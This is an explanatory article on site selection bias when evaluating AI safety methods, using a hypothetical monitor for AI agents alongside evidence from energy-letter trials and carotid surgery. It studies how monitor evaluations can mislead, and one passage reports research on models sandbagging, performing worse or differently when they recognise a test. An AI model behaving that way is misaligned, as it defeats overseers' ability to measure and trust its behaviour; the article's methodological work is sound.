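# Selection bias from choosing well-studied sites for evaluating AI safety methods

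## What does it mean for the choice of sites to bias an evaluation?

Site selection bias is a systematic difference between a method's results in an evaluation and the results it would give across all the places where people intend to use it, caused by how the evaluators came to test where they did. Economists and medical researchers have worried about this bias for decades, because job-training schemes and surgical procedures often work best where they are first tried. The same worry applies to AI safety methods, meaning techniques that prevent, detect or limit harmful behaviour or errors in the use of an AI system.

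Suppose a company makes a monitor for AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as opening files, running code and sending requests to other programs. The monitor reads the record of what an agent did and raises an alert when something looks wrong. The company tests it at a firm whose engineers helped build it. Those engineers know what each alert means and have tuned the monitor to their own code, and a security team follows up on whatever it flags. The monitor does well, and the company then sells it to several thousand firms that have no safety staff, where the alerts go to whoever looks after the computers. Those buyers would like to know whether the test result holds for them.

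Both halves of this case have real counterparts, though in unrelated products. The trade publication SecurityBrief reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had run a monitor over its own coding agents for five months, with its own safety-oversight and incident-response teams reviewing escalated alerts. In October 2026 the software firm Codenotary launched an agent monitor for small and mid-sized businesses that does not require a dedicated security team, as Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Codenotary launches AgentMon Start for small businesses*. Businesses without one are common. In the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) found that 31% of UK businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and that only 24% of these had any cyber security practices for managing its risks. Among large businesses, 76% had a formal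 incident response plan, compared with 21% of those in the smallest size class.

### Sites, effects and validity

In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, the economist Hunt Allcott (2015) defines a site as a setting in which someone might carry out or evaluate a programme. A site has three parts: a population of individuals, a treatment as implemented, and an economic environment. Treatments with the same name can differ between sites, as when two hospitals offer the same operation with different surgeons. For an AI safety method, the population is the users and the work they give the system. The environment is mostly technical, and includes the tools the agent can reach and the permissions it holds. The treatment is the method as implemented, including the alert settings and the people who read the alerts. The site therefore also includes the operator, which is the organisation that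 runs the method.

Study sites are the sites where an evaluation took place. The target population is all the sites to which someone means to apply the conclusion, which here is every firm that buys the monitor. The sampling frame is the list from which evaluators can in practice draw their study sites, and it may include only a vendor's contacts.

An evaluation can report two different quantities, which arguments about safety methods often confuse. The effect is how much the method changes an outcome at a site, and the level of performance is the outcome with the method in place. Suppose that at the firm that helped build the monitor, 10 harmful actions per 1,000 agent tasks get through without it and 2 get through with it, so the effect is 8 fewer and the level is 2. At a small customer, 40 get through without it and 30 with it. The effect there is larger, at 10 fewer, but the level is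 fifteen times worse. A buyer deciding whether the monitor is worth its price needs to know the effect, while an insurer deciding whether the firm is now safe enough needs to know the level.

OpenAI's claim that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported is about the monitor's level of performance. It also depends on the site, because the comparison relies on employees who notice odd behaviour by agents and have a channel for reporting it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, describes less watchful users. Its participants rarely monitored their agents in real time, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning unprompted. They mostly handed over small tasks and reviewed the output afterwards.

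A study has internal validity if it correctly measures the effect at its own sites. Trials of AI tools face both familiar and new threats to internal validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists, among others, people in the comparison group secretly using an AI model and developers updating the model partway through the trial. A study has external validity if its result holds for other people, settings, versions and outcomes. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, trace failures of external validity to differences in subjects, setting, treatment (including staff training) and outcomes (for example, when one study follows people for longer than another). All four can vary between sites.

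External validity can only be judged for a particular target. A test at a large laboratory may be an excellent guide to other large laboratories but a poor one to dental practices. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) accordingly asks evaluators to state which population their test represents and why that population is the right one for the intended use. Whether a problem affects the measurement itself or only its external validity also depends on the claim being made. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a token limit, a cap on how much text a model may process. A tight cap makes the measurement invalid if the benchmark is presented as a measure of what an agent is capable of. If the benchmark is presented only as a measure of that agent under that cap, the measurement is sound, and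 the problem arises when someone applies the score to other conditions.

### From one site to another, and from many to many

Allcott sets out the assumptions needed to apply an effect measured at study sites to other sites. He writes τₛ(x) for the average effect at site s among individuals with measured characteristics x. For the monitor, individuals with the same x might be developers of similar experience who give their agents similar work. Comparing such individuals across sites accounts for the differences that evaluators have measured, so the assumptions concern the differences they haven't measured.

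To go from a single study site to a single target site, the effects at the two must be equal:

τ₁(x) = τ₂(x)

Allcott calls this assumption homogeneous site effects and thinks it is rarely plausible. It would hold if people were assigned to the two sites more or less at random, and if the surroundings and the way staff carried out the programme were the same at both. Yet anyone who tests at one firm and advises another relies on it, usually without saying so. The habit is common in AI. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) observes that people often run AI benchmarks once in a single setting and reduce the results to one pass rate, and that no regulator would accept a product safety test done this way.

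To go from many study sites to many target sites, a weaker assumption will do. Let Dₛ equal 1 if site s is a study site and 0 if it is a target site where no evaluation took place. Then, over a large number of sites, the average effects in the two groups must match:

E[τₛ(x) | Dₛ = 1] = E[τₛ(x) | Dₛ = 0]

Effects may now differ from site to site by any amount, as long as the differences average out. Allcott calls this condition "no site selection bias", and site selection bias occurs when the condition doesn't hold.

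Whether the differences average out depends on how sites get into the study. Suppose that 1,000 firms use the monitor and that it prevents anything from 0 to 20 harmful actions per 1,000 tasks, with a mean of 6. An evaluator who draws 50 firms by lottery will get a mean near 6. The remaining error is due to chance, so it is as likely to make the monitor look better as worse, and it shrinks as the evaluator draws more firms. A lottery also matches the sample to the population on unmeasured characteristics as well as measured ones, within the limits of sampling error, as the methodologist William Shadish and colleagues explain in a passage reproduced in *How to Assess the External Validity and Model Validity of Therapeutic Trials*. This matters because evaluators seldom know every moderator, meaning every site characteristic that changes the size of the effect.

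Now suppose the evaluator takes the first 50 firms to answer an email. Their mean might be 6, or it might be 12 because firms with keen security staff answer such emails. Recruiting another 50 firms in the same way would not correct this bias. Allcott's data come from a programme of letters about household energy use, where even ten early trials in different parts of the United States gave too optimistic a forecast for later sites.

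Evaluators often choose sites for convenience even when they wanted a better method. The planners of the American evaluation of the Job Training Partnership Act, a federal training law of 1982, first hoped to select training sites at random within 20 groups defined by size, region and a measure of programme quality. In the end they approached 200 sites and 16 agreed. *Cluster Sampling Bias in Government-Sponsored Evaluations*, a review of employment and welfare pilots in England, describes a similar compromise, in which evaluators decide in advance how many urban and rural districts they need, then fill the places with the districts that are easiest to persuade. But the review also found that districts with features likely to enhance a programme's effect were no more likely than others to be in the sample. Choosing sites for convenience removes the guarantee that differences between sites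 average out, so whether they do has to be checked in each case.

### The sense of "bias"

Site selection bias is an error in generalizing from a study's sites to other sites. Allcott is explicit that it does not mean the study has mismeasured the effect at its own sites. The engineers who tested the monitor may have run a faultless trial, randomly assigning agents to run with or without it, and their figure of 8 fewer harmful actions may be exactly right for their firm but wrong as a forecast for the customers.

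Bouyamourn (2025), in *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts*, puts this into a formula. If a study estimates the effect at its own sites without bias, the expected squared error of its result, taken as an estimate for the target population, splits into two parts:

expected squared error = (effect in target population − effect at study sites)² + σ²

Here σ² is the statistical noise in the estimate. A longer test with more users reduces σ² but doesn't change the squared gap. If the customers' true average is 3, the gap is 5 whether the test covered a thousand tasks or ten million. OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of records of agents at work, which is strong evidence about OpenAI but little evidence about a firm of twelve people.

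Bouyamourn adds that nobody can diagnose the gap from the experiment's results alone, because a trial with a large gap can produce the same results as a trial with none. An evaluator also needs data on how the target sites differ, or results from some of those sites.

Degtiar and Rose note that the effect in a study may be larger or smaller than the effect in the target population, and Allcott gives reasons for both. Capable partners may run a programme unusually well, or they may already have so many good programmes that one more adds little. Calling an evaluation biased therefore doesn't imply that the monitor will work less well elsewhere, or that anyone rigged the test. Allcott regards the choices of site as mostly rational, since it makes sense to begin where a programme will do the most good.

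### What makes a site well-studied

People call a site well-studied because researchers have studied it before, its operators are experienced, or the organisation cooperates with evaluators. These tend to occur together, but each can occur without the others.

At a well-studied site, someone has already collected data, so evaluators know what is normal there. Such sites do not necessarily have better results on every measure. Allcott compared American hospitals that had hosted at least one registered clinical trial with hospitals that had hosted none. The trial hospitals were larger, offered more advanced technology and followed recommended surgical processes more closely, and fewer of their patients died of heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia. But their patients rated doctors and nurses as worse communicators and had higher rates of hospital-acquired conditions, though Allcott cautions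 that the higher rates may reflect which patients go to such hospitals.

A site's experience is the experience of the people who run the method there. In the 1990s, two large trials tested carotid endarterectomy, an operation on an artery in the neck. They admitted only institutions and surgeons that had experience with the procedure and low past death rates. The trials found the operation relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. Allcott cites later work by Wennberg and colleagues, who found significantly higher mortality at hospitals outside the trials. Drugs might have been better for some patients at some of those hospitals. A bank that has a first-rate security team but admits no outside researchers has this kind of experience but neither of the other two features.

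The 16 job-training sites were at least willing to let evaluators in, but such cooperation is weak evidence of skill. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, for example, cooperated with researchers by describing how they worked, and they described working mostly without watching their agents.

An evaluator who worries that staff experience biases the results can look for a cooperative firm with novice staff. Bias from cooperation itself is harder to address, because the evaluator knows least about the firms that refuse.

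### Other reasons why a test may mislead

AI evaluations can go wrong in ways unrelated to the choice of sites, and some schemes group these problems together. For example, the grading rubric in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) puts realistic test conditions, cherry-picking and a model's awareness of being tested all under external validity. That is reasonable for grading a paper, since a problem with any of them weakens the inference from test to use. But it is more useful to separate them when trying to fix the problems, because the remedies differ.

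A model may notice signs that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models performed worse under evaluation than in other contexts, a pattern known as sandbagging. Choosing sites at random would not help if the model could recognize the test at every site. Conversely, a monitor that runs on real work at its developer's own offices may avoid this problem entirely and still suffer from site selection bias.

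Test questions may also leak into a model's training data, so that a good score reflects memory. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) separates three conditions that an evaluation must meet: (1) enough data to tell a signal from noise, (2) inputs that represent those of deployment, and (3) evidence that a pass reflects a real safety property and not something the model has learned for the test. Leaked questions violate the third condition, and replacing them with fresh ones fixes the problem. But if the sites are unrepresentative, fresh questions from the same sites still violate the second condition.

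Selective publication happens later, once the results are in. A developer who tests a monitor at twenty randomly chosen firms and publishes only the best three results has selected by outcome, and publishing the other seventeen would correct this. Site selection bias can arise even when the developer publishes everything. Readers of AI safety claims have reason to worry about both. The University of Cambridge article *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that the developers of only four of 30 leading AI agents had published formal safety and evaluation documents about the agents themselves, although developers shared plenty of data on what the agents can do. The lack of documents does not prove that anyone is hiding bad results, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell which sites the developers tried or left out.

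## How can well-studied sites make a method look better, or worse?

A short formula gives the size and direction of site selection bias.

### The covariance formula

Let t(s) be a method's effect at site s, and let p(s) be the chance that evaluators study it. p might be one half for a firm that often hosts researchers and close to zero for one that no researcher has heard of. The average effect in the target population, counting every site equally, is mean(t).

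Now draw one study site, with each site's chance in proportion to its p. A site with twice the p is twice as likely to come up, so the expected result is an average of the effects weighted by p:

expected result = Σ p(s)t(s) / Σ p(s) = mean(p × t) / mean(p)

Subtracting the population average gives the bias:

bias = [mean(p × t) − mean(p) × mean(t)] / mean(p)

The part in square brackets is the definition of a covariance, so

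bias = Cov(p, t) / mean(p)

The covariance is positive if the sites that evaluators favour tend to have larger effects than the rest, and negative if they tend to have smaller ones. If a site's chance of being studied is unrelated to its effect, the covariance and the bias are both zero. Dividing by mean(p) makes the bias depend only on relative chances. For example, halving every site's chance would halve both the covariance and the mean, leaving the bias unchanged.

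Survey researchers have long used this formula, with p as the chance that a person answers a questionnaire. Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, credit a version of it to Bethlehem and note that nonresponse makes the covariance hard to estimate. Evaluators of safety methods have the same difficulty because they have no results from the sites they didn't study.

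A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, so the formula can also take this form:

bias = correlation(p, t) × SD(t) × [SD(p) / mean(p)]

The bias is therefore large when selection is strongly correlated with the method's effect, when the effect varies a lot between sites, and when some sites are far more likely than others to be in the study. If any of these three factors is zero, there is no bias. For example, a method that works equally well at every site can be tested at any of them without this bias. *External Validity in Policy Evaluations that Choose Sites Purposively* (Olsen, Orr and colleagues, 2013) also models the bias as a product of three factors, according to a World Bank blog post on external validity. *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias* (Andrews and Oster, 2017) reaches a similar result for trials that use volunteers or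 hand-picked locations.

A low participation rate doesn't prove that a study is biased. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the measured bias. In one comparison, a quick survey with a 25% response rate and a slower one with 50% gave statistically indistinguishable answers on 77 of 84 items. But surveys can be biased when people's reasons for taking part are related to what the survey measures. People who volunteer are more willing to answer surveys, so surveys overstate how common volunteering is, and they tend to overstate it more when response rates are lower. When only 16 of 200 job-training sites agree to an evaluation, the refusals are a reason to ask why those 16 agreed.

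### An invented example with 100 deployments

In this invented example, 100 firms use a monitor for AI agents. Twenty of these deployments are well-studied in all the senses given earlier, and the other 80 are ordinary. Every deployment has the same number of serious failures. Operators catch some failures without the monitor and more with it.

| | Well-studied | Ordinary | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
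| Number of deployments | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Failures caught without the monitor | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Failures caught with the monitor | 90% | 60% | 66% |
| Gain from the monitor | 10 points | 30 points | 26 points |
| Chance of being studied | 0.40 | 0.025 | 0.10 |

An evaluator who tests only at well-studied deployments will report that operators with the monitor catch 90% of serious failures and that the monitor adds 10 points to the catch rate. Across the whole population of deployments, operators with the monitor catch only 66%, so about a third of serious failures get through, and the monitor adds 26 points. The test therefore makes the deployments look much safer than they are and the monitor much less useful.

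Evaluators usually reach some ordinary sites too. With the chances in the table, they can expect to study 8 well-studied deployments and 2 ordinary ones, and the expected level of performance is (8 × 90 + 2 × 60) / 10 = 84%. The formula should give the difference between this and 66%, with the level in place of the effect:

mean(p × level) = 0.2 × 0.40 × 90 + 0.8 × 0.025 × 60 = 8.4

mean(p) × mean(level) = 0.10 × 66 = 6.6

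bias = (8.4 − 6.6) / 0.10 = 18 points

The same steps for the gain give (1.4 − 2.6) / 0.10, or −12 points, so the evaluators can expect to report a gain of 14 points instead of 26.

The two errors have opposite signs because the level is the sum of what operators catch unaided and what the monitor adds. Operators at the sites in this study would on average catch 70% of failures unaided, which accounts for most of the level measured there. The population average is 40%, so this part of the level is 30 points too high. The monitor's gain is understated by 12 points, so the level as a whole is 18 points too high.

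Choosing well-studied sites can therefore make a site that uses the monitor look safer than it would elsewhere, while making the monitor seem to add less. The National Research Council makes the same point about surveys, where nonresponse bias applies to a particular estimate, not to the whole survey. Andrews and Oster illustrate it with a long-running American survey of young people that deliberately included extra members of some groups. The raw sample is far from representative on race but nearly representative on gender, because the survey's designers did not select on gender.

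The understated gain depends on the table's assumption that ordinary operators can make good use of the monitor. Suppose instead that staff at the ordinary firms leave most of the alerts unread, so the monitor raises their catch rate only from 30% to 35%. The mean gain across all 100 deployments is then 6 points. A test at well-studied sites still finds a gain of 10 points, so it overstates the gain as well as the level. The test alone can't show how well ordinary operators use the monitor.

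### Why more sites of the same sort don't help

Suppose the evaluators draw ten sites with the chances in the table. Performance at sites drawn this way has a standard deviation of 12 points, so the average over ten sites will typically fall within about 4 points of 84%. If they draw 100 sites in the same way from a much larger population with the same make-up, the average will typically fall within about 1 point of 84%. The error bars shrink by two-thirds but are still centred on a number 18 points too high. The bias remains because the number of sites doesn't appear in the formula, and drawing more of them doesn't change the covariance or the mean of p.

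The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives a version that holds exactly for any dataset, however it came about. If f is the fraction of the population in the data, the error of the average is

error = correlation × √((1 − f) / f) × SD

where the correlation is between being in the data and having a high value. His main example is a very large survey before the American presidential election of 2016. He estimates that the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in the survey was about −0.005, which looks negligible. Yet it was enough to make the answers of about 2.3 million people no more accurate than those of a simple random sample of about 400. In Meng's words, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." A comment quoted in *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) blames the paradox on error bars that count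 only sampling error and leave out the rest.

Meng's formula also shows when more data do help. The error falls to zero if f reaches 1, because studying every site leaves no room for selection. In the invented population, evaluators who had tested all 20 well-studied deployments would have to move on to ordinary ones. After they tested 20 of those, the average across all 40 would be 75%, only 9 points too high. The improvement comes from including ordinary deployments, so an evaluator could get it sooner by sampling them on purpose.

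### What each feature of a well-studied site does to the result

Prior research at a site usually means somebody has tuned the method to it. Engineers with months of logs can set a monitor's thresholds to ignore the site's harmless oddities, which raises both the level and the gain. A customer who installs the product with its default settings gets neither benefit. Good records also help staff judge whether an alert is right. But they can reduce the gain, since a team that has studied its own logs for years may already catch much of what the monitor would flag. Selection bias can also arise without a trial. Allcott points out that places with data good enough for researchers to analyse after the fact may also have unusual institutions, and therefore unusual results.

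Experienced operators use a method correctly, which almost by definition raises the level. They could raise or lower the gain, depending on whether their skill multiplies the method's effect or replaces it. Allcott's trial hospitals, which have more advanced technology, suggest how skill might multiply the effect. If an operation works better with that technology, it will work less well at hospitals without it. Allcott calls this "ability bias" because technology, size and skill all make a hospital better at research and so more likely to host a trial.

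An intervention may have less to improve at a well-run site, as microfinance suggests. Allcott compared lenders that had worked with academics on randomized trials, about 2% of the 1,903 in a global database, with the rest. The partners made smaller loans, and there was weaker evidence that less of their lending was at risk and that more of their borrowers were women. All of these differences suggest fewer defaults. A new repayment scheme would then have fewer defaults to prevent at the partners, so its effect might be larger at the lenders that hadn't worked with academics. These comparisons show only that the sites differ in ways that could matter, not how the effects differ.

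An AI monitor probably involves both mechanisms. An alert is useless without somebody competent to read it, but that same person might have noticed the failure unaided. I would expect the first mechanism to dominate for a monitor that only raises alerts, and the second for one that blocks harmful actions by itself, though 

that is only a guess from how the two kinds of monitor work.

Staff at cooperating sites are more motivated. Managers who have agreed to a trial tell their staff to take it seriously, and staff who know that evaluators are watching are more likely to follow up alerts. Organisations that cooperate also tend to be those that expect good results. Allcott cites the economist Lant Pritchett's argument that organisations are more open to independent evaluation when they already know that their programmes work. *The fiscal cost of weak governance*, a study of teacher absence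 in India, similarly cites evidence that partners are more willing to evaluate a programme rigorously where it is more likely to succeed. It adds that good results from programmes run by charities may not recur when governments run them.

But an organisation may cooperate for reasons that make the method look worse. Hosting an evaluation has fixed costs, which large organisations can bear more easily. In Allcott's energy programme, whose letters compared each household with its neighbours, large utilities tended to serve cities. People there are less likely to know their neighbours, so they may care less about the comparison. Utilities that were keen on saving energy ran other schemes too, which could push the effect in either direction. A household might respond to the letter by signing up for subsidised insulation, or it might already have the insulation and so save less by turning down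 the heating.

### Ahlin's model of a site that must agree to a risk

In *Site Selection and External Validity in Observational and Experimental Settings*, the economist Christian Ahlin (2023) analyzes what happens when an experimenter must find a site willing to try something that could make matters worse. His main examples are microfinance lenders, whose default rates might rise if they change their terms. A monitor that can stop an AI agent is risky in the same way because it may halt legitimate work, though the risk is much lower if the monitor only keeps a log.

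In the model, each site has a manager who wants the same outcome that the researcher measures. The effect at a site has three parts:

effect at site s = τ + o(s) + u(s)

Here τ is the average effect over all sites, o(s) is the part of site s's difference from that average that its manager can foresee, and u(s) is the part the manager can't. The manager's forecast is therefore τ + o(s). A manager free to adopt the treatment without a trial would do so if this forecast was positive.

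A manager who receives an offer of a trial has more to weigh. The trial treats a fraction λ of the people at the site, and hosting it costs k per person. With probability φ it reveals the true effect, and afterwards the manager keeps the treatment only if it looks worthwhile. If δ is the weight that the manager gives to the period after the trial, the manager agrees when

(1 − δ)λ[τ + o(s)] + δ(1 − φ)max{τ + o(s), 0} + δφE[max{τ + o(s) + u(s), 0}] > (1 − δ)k

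The terms on the left are the expected gain or loss during the trial, the later gain if the trial reveals nothing, and the later gain if it reveals the true effect. Only the first term can be negative. A manager with a poor forecast will therefore agree only if the chance of learning something useful outweighs the expected loss and the cost.

Often it won't. Ahlin shows that if hosting costs nothing, managers with negative forecasts still refuse when they are impatient enough, when they expect the trial to reveal little, or when they are nearly certain of the effect already. Distrust of the research team lowers the expected value of the trial, and so does the hope that some other site will run it and publish the answer. High hosting costs make managers choosier still. When only managers with positive forecasts agree, the bias is

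bias = E[o(s) | o(s) > −τ]

which is the average foreseeable advantage of the sites that say yes. It is upward whenever some sites refuse.

Suppose managers at half the sites correctly forecast a gain of 6 points, and managers at the other half correctly forecast a loss of 4. The average effect across all sites is a gain of 1 point. Only the sites expecting a gain agree to a trial, so trials show a gain of about 6 points, even when repeated at every willing site. With two kinds of site like this, the bias equals the difference between their effects multiplied by the share of sites that refuse, which here is 10 × 0.5, or 5 points. If nine in ten sites refused, the bias would be 9 points.

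Which sites agree to a trial depends on why the gains they expect differ. Ahlin imagines an accounting system that would bring every firm to the same standard. The firms with the worst accounts have the most to gain and volunteer, so a trial overstates the gain but gets the final level right. This reverses the pattern in the 100 deployments, where evaluators favour strong operators with little to gain. In another of Ahlin's cases, all firms start out alike but the system suits some better than others. Those firms volunteer, and the trial overstates both the gain and the final level. To determine the direction of the bias, an evaluator therefore has to find out whether sites entered the study because they were capable, they needed help or the method suited them.

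Ahlin concludes that a randomized trial can be more misleading than a simple comparison of sites that adopted a treatment with sites that didn't. Economists distrust such comparisons because adopters differ from the rest. A trial removes the differences in how sites would have done without the treatment, but it keeps the bias from sites choosing to take part. In the simple comparison, the two biases can partly cancel. In the accounting case, the trial is more misleading if fewer than half the sites would agree to it. Ahlin offers no data on how often this happens. In Allcott's energy data, by contrast, trials at other sites were a better guide to the effect at a site than non-experimental estimates from the site itself.

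Some trials should suffer little from this bias. In the model, every site agrees to a trial, and the bias disappears, if the trial costs the site nothing, treats only a small fraction of it and gives the manager a fair chance of learning something. Ahlin suggests paying sites enough that nearly all of those approached accept. Insuring them against losses is another option, though an insured site has less reason to make the treatment work.

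Ahlin assumes that managers care about the outcome the researcher measures, which fits AI safety methods poorly. A manager deciding whether to host a test of a monitor may think mainly about interrupted work, and hardly at all about how many harmful actions the monitor would prevent. Consent would then depend on how much disruption the manager expects. The measured safety effect would be biased only to the extent that disruption and the safety effect are correlated across sites, and the bias could go in either direction.

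Readers could judge such cases better if evaluators published the list of sites they approached and what each site refused or renegotiated, as Ahlin recommends. Evaluators often report much less. Among the English employment and welfare pilots in *Cluster Sampling Bias in Government-Sponsored Evaluations*, only about four in ten studies reported even the variables evaluators had used to choose districts.

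## How large has the bias been where it could be measured?

Few researchers have measured site selection bias, because the necessary data rarely exist. Allcott explains that just as a researcher needs many people to measure bias from the choice of participants, measuring bias from the choice of sites requires many sites, each with a sound trial of the same treatment. The researcher also needs some way to find out what the treatment does at places that hadn't yet tested it. Trials are expensive, so researchers rarely test the same treatment at more than a handful of sites.

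Site selection bias is harder to measure when trials are small. The American job-training evaluation that ended up with 16 sites had an average of only 270 people at each. Allcott cites a reanalysis by Heckman and Smith, who found that with samples this small they could not rule out that the training worked equally well everywhere. If it did, there was no site selection bias, but the data would have looked much the same if the effects had varied and the bias had been large.

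### Home energy letters at 111 sites

The best measurement comes from the energy letters mentioned earlier. The company Opower sends them to households on behalf of electricity utilities. Each letter compares the household's energy use with that of its 100 nearest neighbours in homes of similar size and gives tips for saving energy. Leaving a random group of households off a mailing list is easy, so nearly every utility that bought the programme also ran a randomized trial of it. By February 2013 there were 111 trials at 58 utilities, covering 8.6 million households, or about one in 12 in the United States. Each trial counts as a site, and some utilities had several because they began with one group of customers and added others later.

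The letters were also much the same everywhere, apart from the utility's name and how often they arrived. Differences in results therefore come mostly from the households and their surroundings, and hardly at all from how well staff ran the programme. In the first year, the letters cut electricity use by between 0.50% and 2.63% across sites, with a mean of 1.31%. That is far more variation than chance would produce in trials of this size.

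Allcott asked how well someone could have forecast the effect at the other 101 sites from the first ten alone. He had detailed records on 508,295 households at the first ten, including their income, type of heating and size of house. He tried two standard ways of using such records to adjust for differences between the early and later households. One estimates how much each characteristic changes the effect, then adjusts the forecast for how common that characteristic is at the later sites. The other gives some of the early households more weight, so that the early group's average characteristics match those of the later sites.

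| | Cut in electricity use | Error in forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First ten sites, measured | 1.67% | |
| Later 101 sites, measured | 1.26% | |
| Later 101 sites, forecast by shifting | 1.92% | 0.66 points too high |
| Later 101 sites, forecast by reweighting | 1.66% | 0.41 points too high |

The errors were small in absolute terms but large relative to the effect. The true mean was 1.26%, and the forecasts were too high by about a third and about a half. Allcott calculates that they would have overstated the first year's savings from a nationwide programme by 560 to 920 million dollars.

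Chance is an unlikely explanation for the first ten sites' results. Effects had a standard deviation of 0.45 points across the 111 sites, so the average of ten randomly chosen sites would typically be off by about 0.14 points. The average of the first ten was off by 0.36 points. All of the first 11 sites had effects of at least 1.34%, while 67 of the next 100 had smaller effects.

### Why the household records didn't help

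Shifting the forecast made it worse than assuming that the later sites would match the early ones. Homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than other homes and were more common at the later sites. The method therefore raised the forecast for those sites by about 0.24 points, although the true effect there was lower. When Allcott forecast each later site separately, the forecasts had no positive correlation with the results. Even with all these records, a forecaster would not have known the direction of the bias.

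The records failed partly because some of the features that mattered belonged to the utility, not the household. Allcott found three routes by which favourable sites came first:

- Utilities often started with heavy users of electricity, who had more to save. Each further group of customers at the same utility saved on average 0.09 points less than the one before, and differences in electricity use account for about a third of that decline.
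- Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and the letters worked better there. This is the positive covariance of the earlier formula. Yet within the first ten sites, measures such as income and the local share of hybrid cars did not predict which households would respond, so the household records gave no warning.
- Utilities owned by investors had little reason to help customers buy less electricity, and most joined only after early trials had succeeded and states had tightened their conservation targets. The effect at these utilities was about half a point smaller than at cooperatives and other non-profits, perhaps because their customers paid less attention to the letters.

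Only the targeting of heavy users was deliberate. To sign up their first ten utilities, Opower's founders approached 50 to 100, starting with people they knew and then making cold calls. Neither the founders nor the utilities knew much about where the letters would work best. The bias arose anyway because the utilities that were keen on saving energy had customers who shared that interest.

Ownership later biased the result in the opposite direction. By 2013 investors owned 74% of the utilities in the programme but only 15% of those outside it, which lowered the programme's average result relative to what the whole country could expect. The wealth and environmentalism of the areas in the programme still raised the average, and by more than ownership lowered it. Applying the mean from all 111 trials to the whole country gives first-year savings of 1.80 billion dollars. Adjusting for the known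 differences between utilities reduces this to 1.45 billion. Even after 111 randomized trials, the simple average was still about a quarter too high, and the adjusted figure may be too high as well.

One reason to doubt the adjusted figure is that known features of utilities explain just under a third of the decline in effect between earlier and later sites. Allcott takes the rest as evidence of unrecorded differences, but some of it could reflect changes between 2008 and 2013 in how households everywhere responded. The 0.41 to 0.66 points are therefore a sound measure of how wrong a forecast from the first ten sites would have been, though it is less certain how much of that error came from site selection.

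The bias was also smaller than the error that randomization prevents. Comparing electricity use before and after the letters at the first ten sites, without a control group, would have put the saving at 2.92%, when it was really 1.67%. That error of 1.25 points is about two to three times as large as the forecasting errors.

Before Opower's programmes, academics tested the idea by hanging energy comparisons on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb. They found effects three to six times larger than those at Opower's first ten sites. Researchers delivered these messages by hand, so the choice of suburb can't explain the whole difference.

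### Surgery by hand-picked surgeons

An AI monitor needs somebody to configure it and read its alerts. That makes carotid endarterectomy, the neck operation mentioned earlier, a closer parallel than Opower's letters, which need no skill to deliver. Surgeons clear a narrowed artery to prevent strokes, but the operation can itself cause a stroke or kill the patient, so the result depends heavily on who performs it.

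The two American trials of the 1990s admitted only hospitals and surgeons with good records. The Asymptomatic Carotid Atherosclerosis Study (ACAS) tested the operation on patients without symptoms, and the North American Symptomatic Carotid Endarterectomy Trial (NASCET) tested it on patients with symptoms. Rothwell (2006), in *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, notes that ACAS initially rejected 40% of the surgeons who applied and later barred those whose patients did badly during the trial.

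To see what happened elsewhere, Wennberg and colleagues (1998), in *Variation in Carotid Endarterectomy Mortality in the Medicare Population*, examined the records of 113,300 patients who had the operation in 1992 and 1993. All were covered by Medicare, the US public health insurance program mainly for people over 65.

| Where patients had the operation | Deaths within 30 days |
|---|---|
| In the ACAS trial | 0.1% |
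| In the NASCET trial | 0.6% |
| At the 86 trial hospitals, Medicare patients | 1.4% |
| At other hospitals that did many of these operations | 1.7% |
| At other hospitals that did an average number | 1.9% |
| At other hospitals that did few | 2.5% |

The choice of hospitals explains only part of the difference between the trials and everyday surgery. After statistical adjustment, a patient's risk of death was 43% lower at a trial hospital than at a hospital that did few of these operations, but only 15% lower than at one that did many (confidence interval 0% to 31%). Even at the trial hospitals, Medicare patients died at more than twice the rate reported in NASCET and 14 times the rate in ACAS. The trials had selected their patients as well as their hospitals, and ACAS had vetted individual surgeons. A trial result could therefore be too optimistic even for a hospital that helped produce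 it. Similarly, a monitor that did well when a firm's best engineers ran it might do worse when other staff at the same firm took over.

Wennberg and colleagues did not compare surgery with drugs, so these death rates measure the level of performance, not the effect of surgery. But when a treatment can do harm, worse performance at some sites can easily mean a smaller effect. Suppose the operation prevents 5 strokes or deaths per 100 patients and causes 2, for a net gain of 3. If less skilled surgeons prevent the same 5 but cause 6, their patients would be better off without it. Rothwell attributes much of the benefit in ACAS to its low operative risk. In 46 reports on the operation published in the five years after the trial, deaths from surgery were eight times as common as in ACAS, and strokes and deaths together were about three times as common.

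The effect of surgery can also differ between sites for reasons unrelated to the surgeons' skill. Rothwell describes a European trial of the same operation in which British patients typically waited more than two months between their last symptoms and joining the trial, compared with three weeks in Belgium and the Netherlands. Surgery prevents strokes best soon after symptoms appear, so its benefit differed greatly between the slow and fast centres, a difference that checking only the surgeons' credentials would not have revealed.

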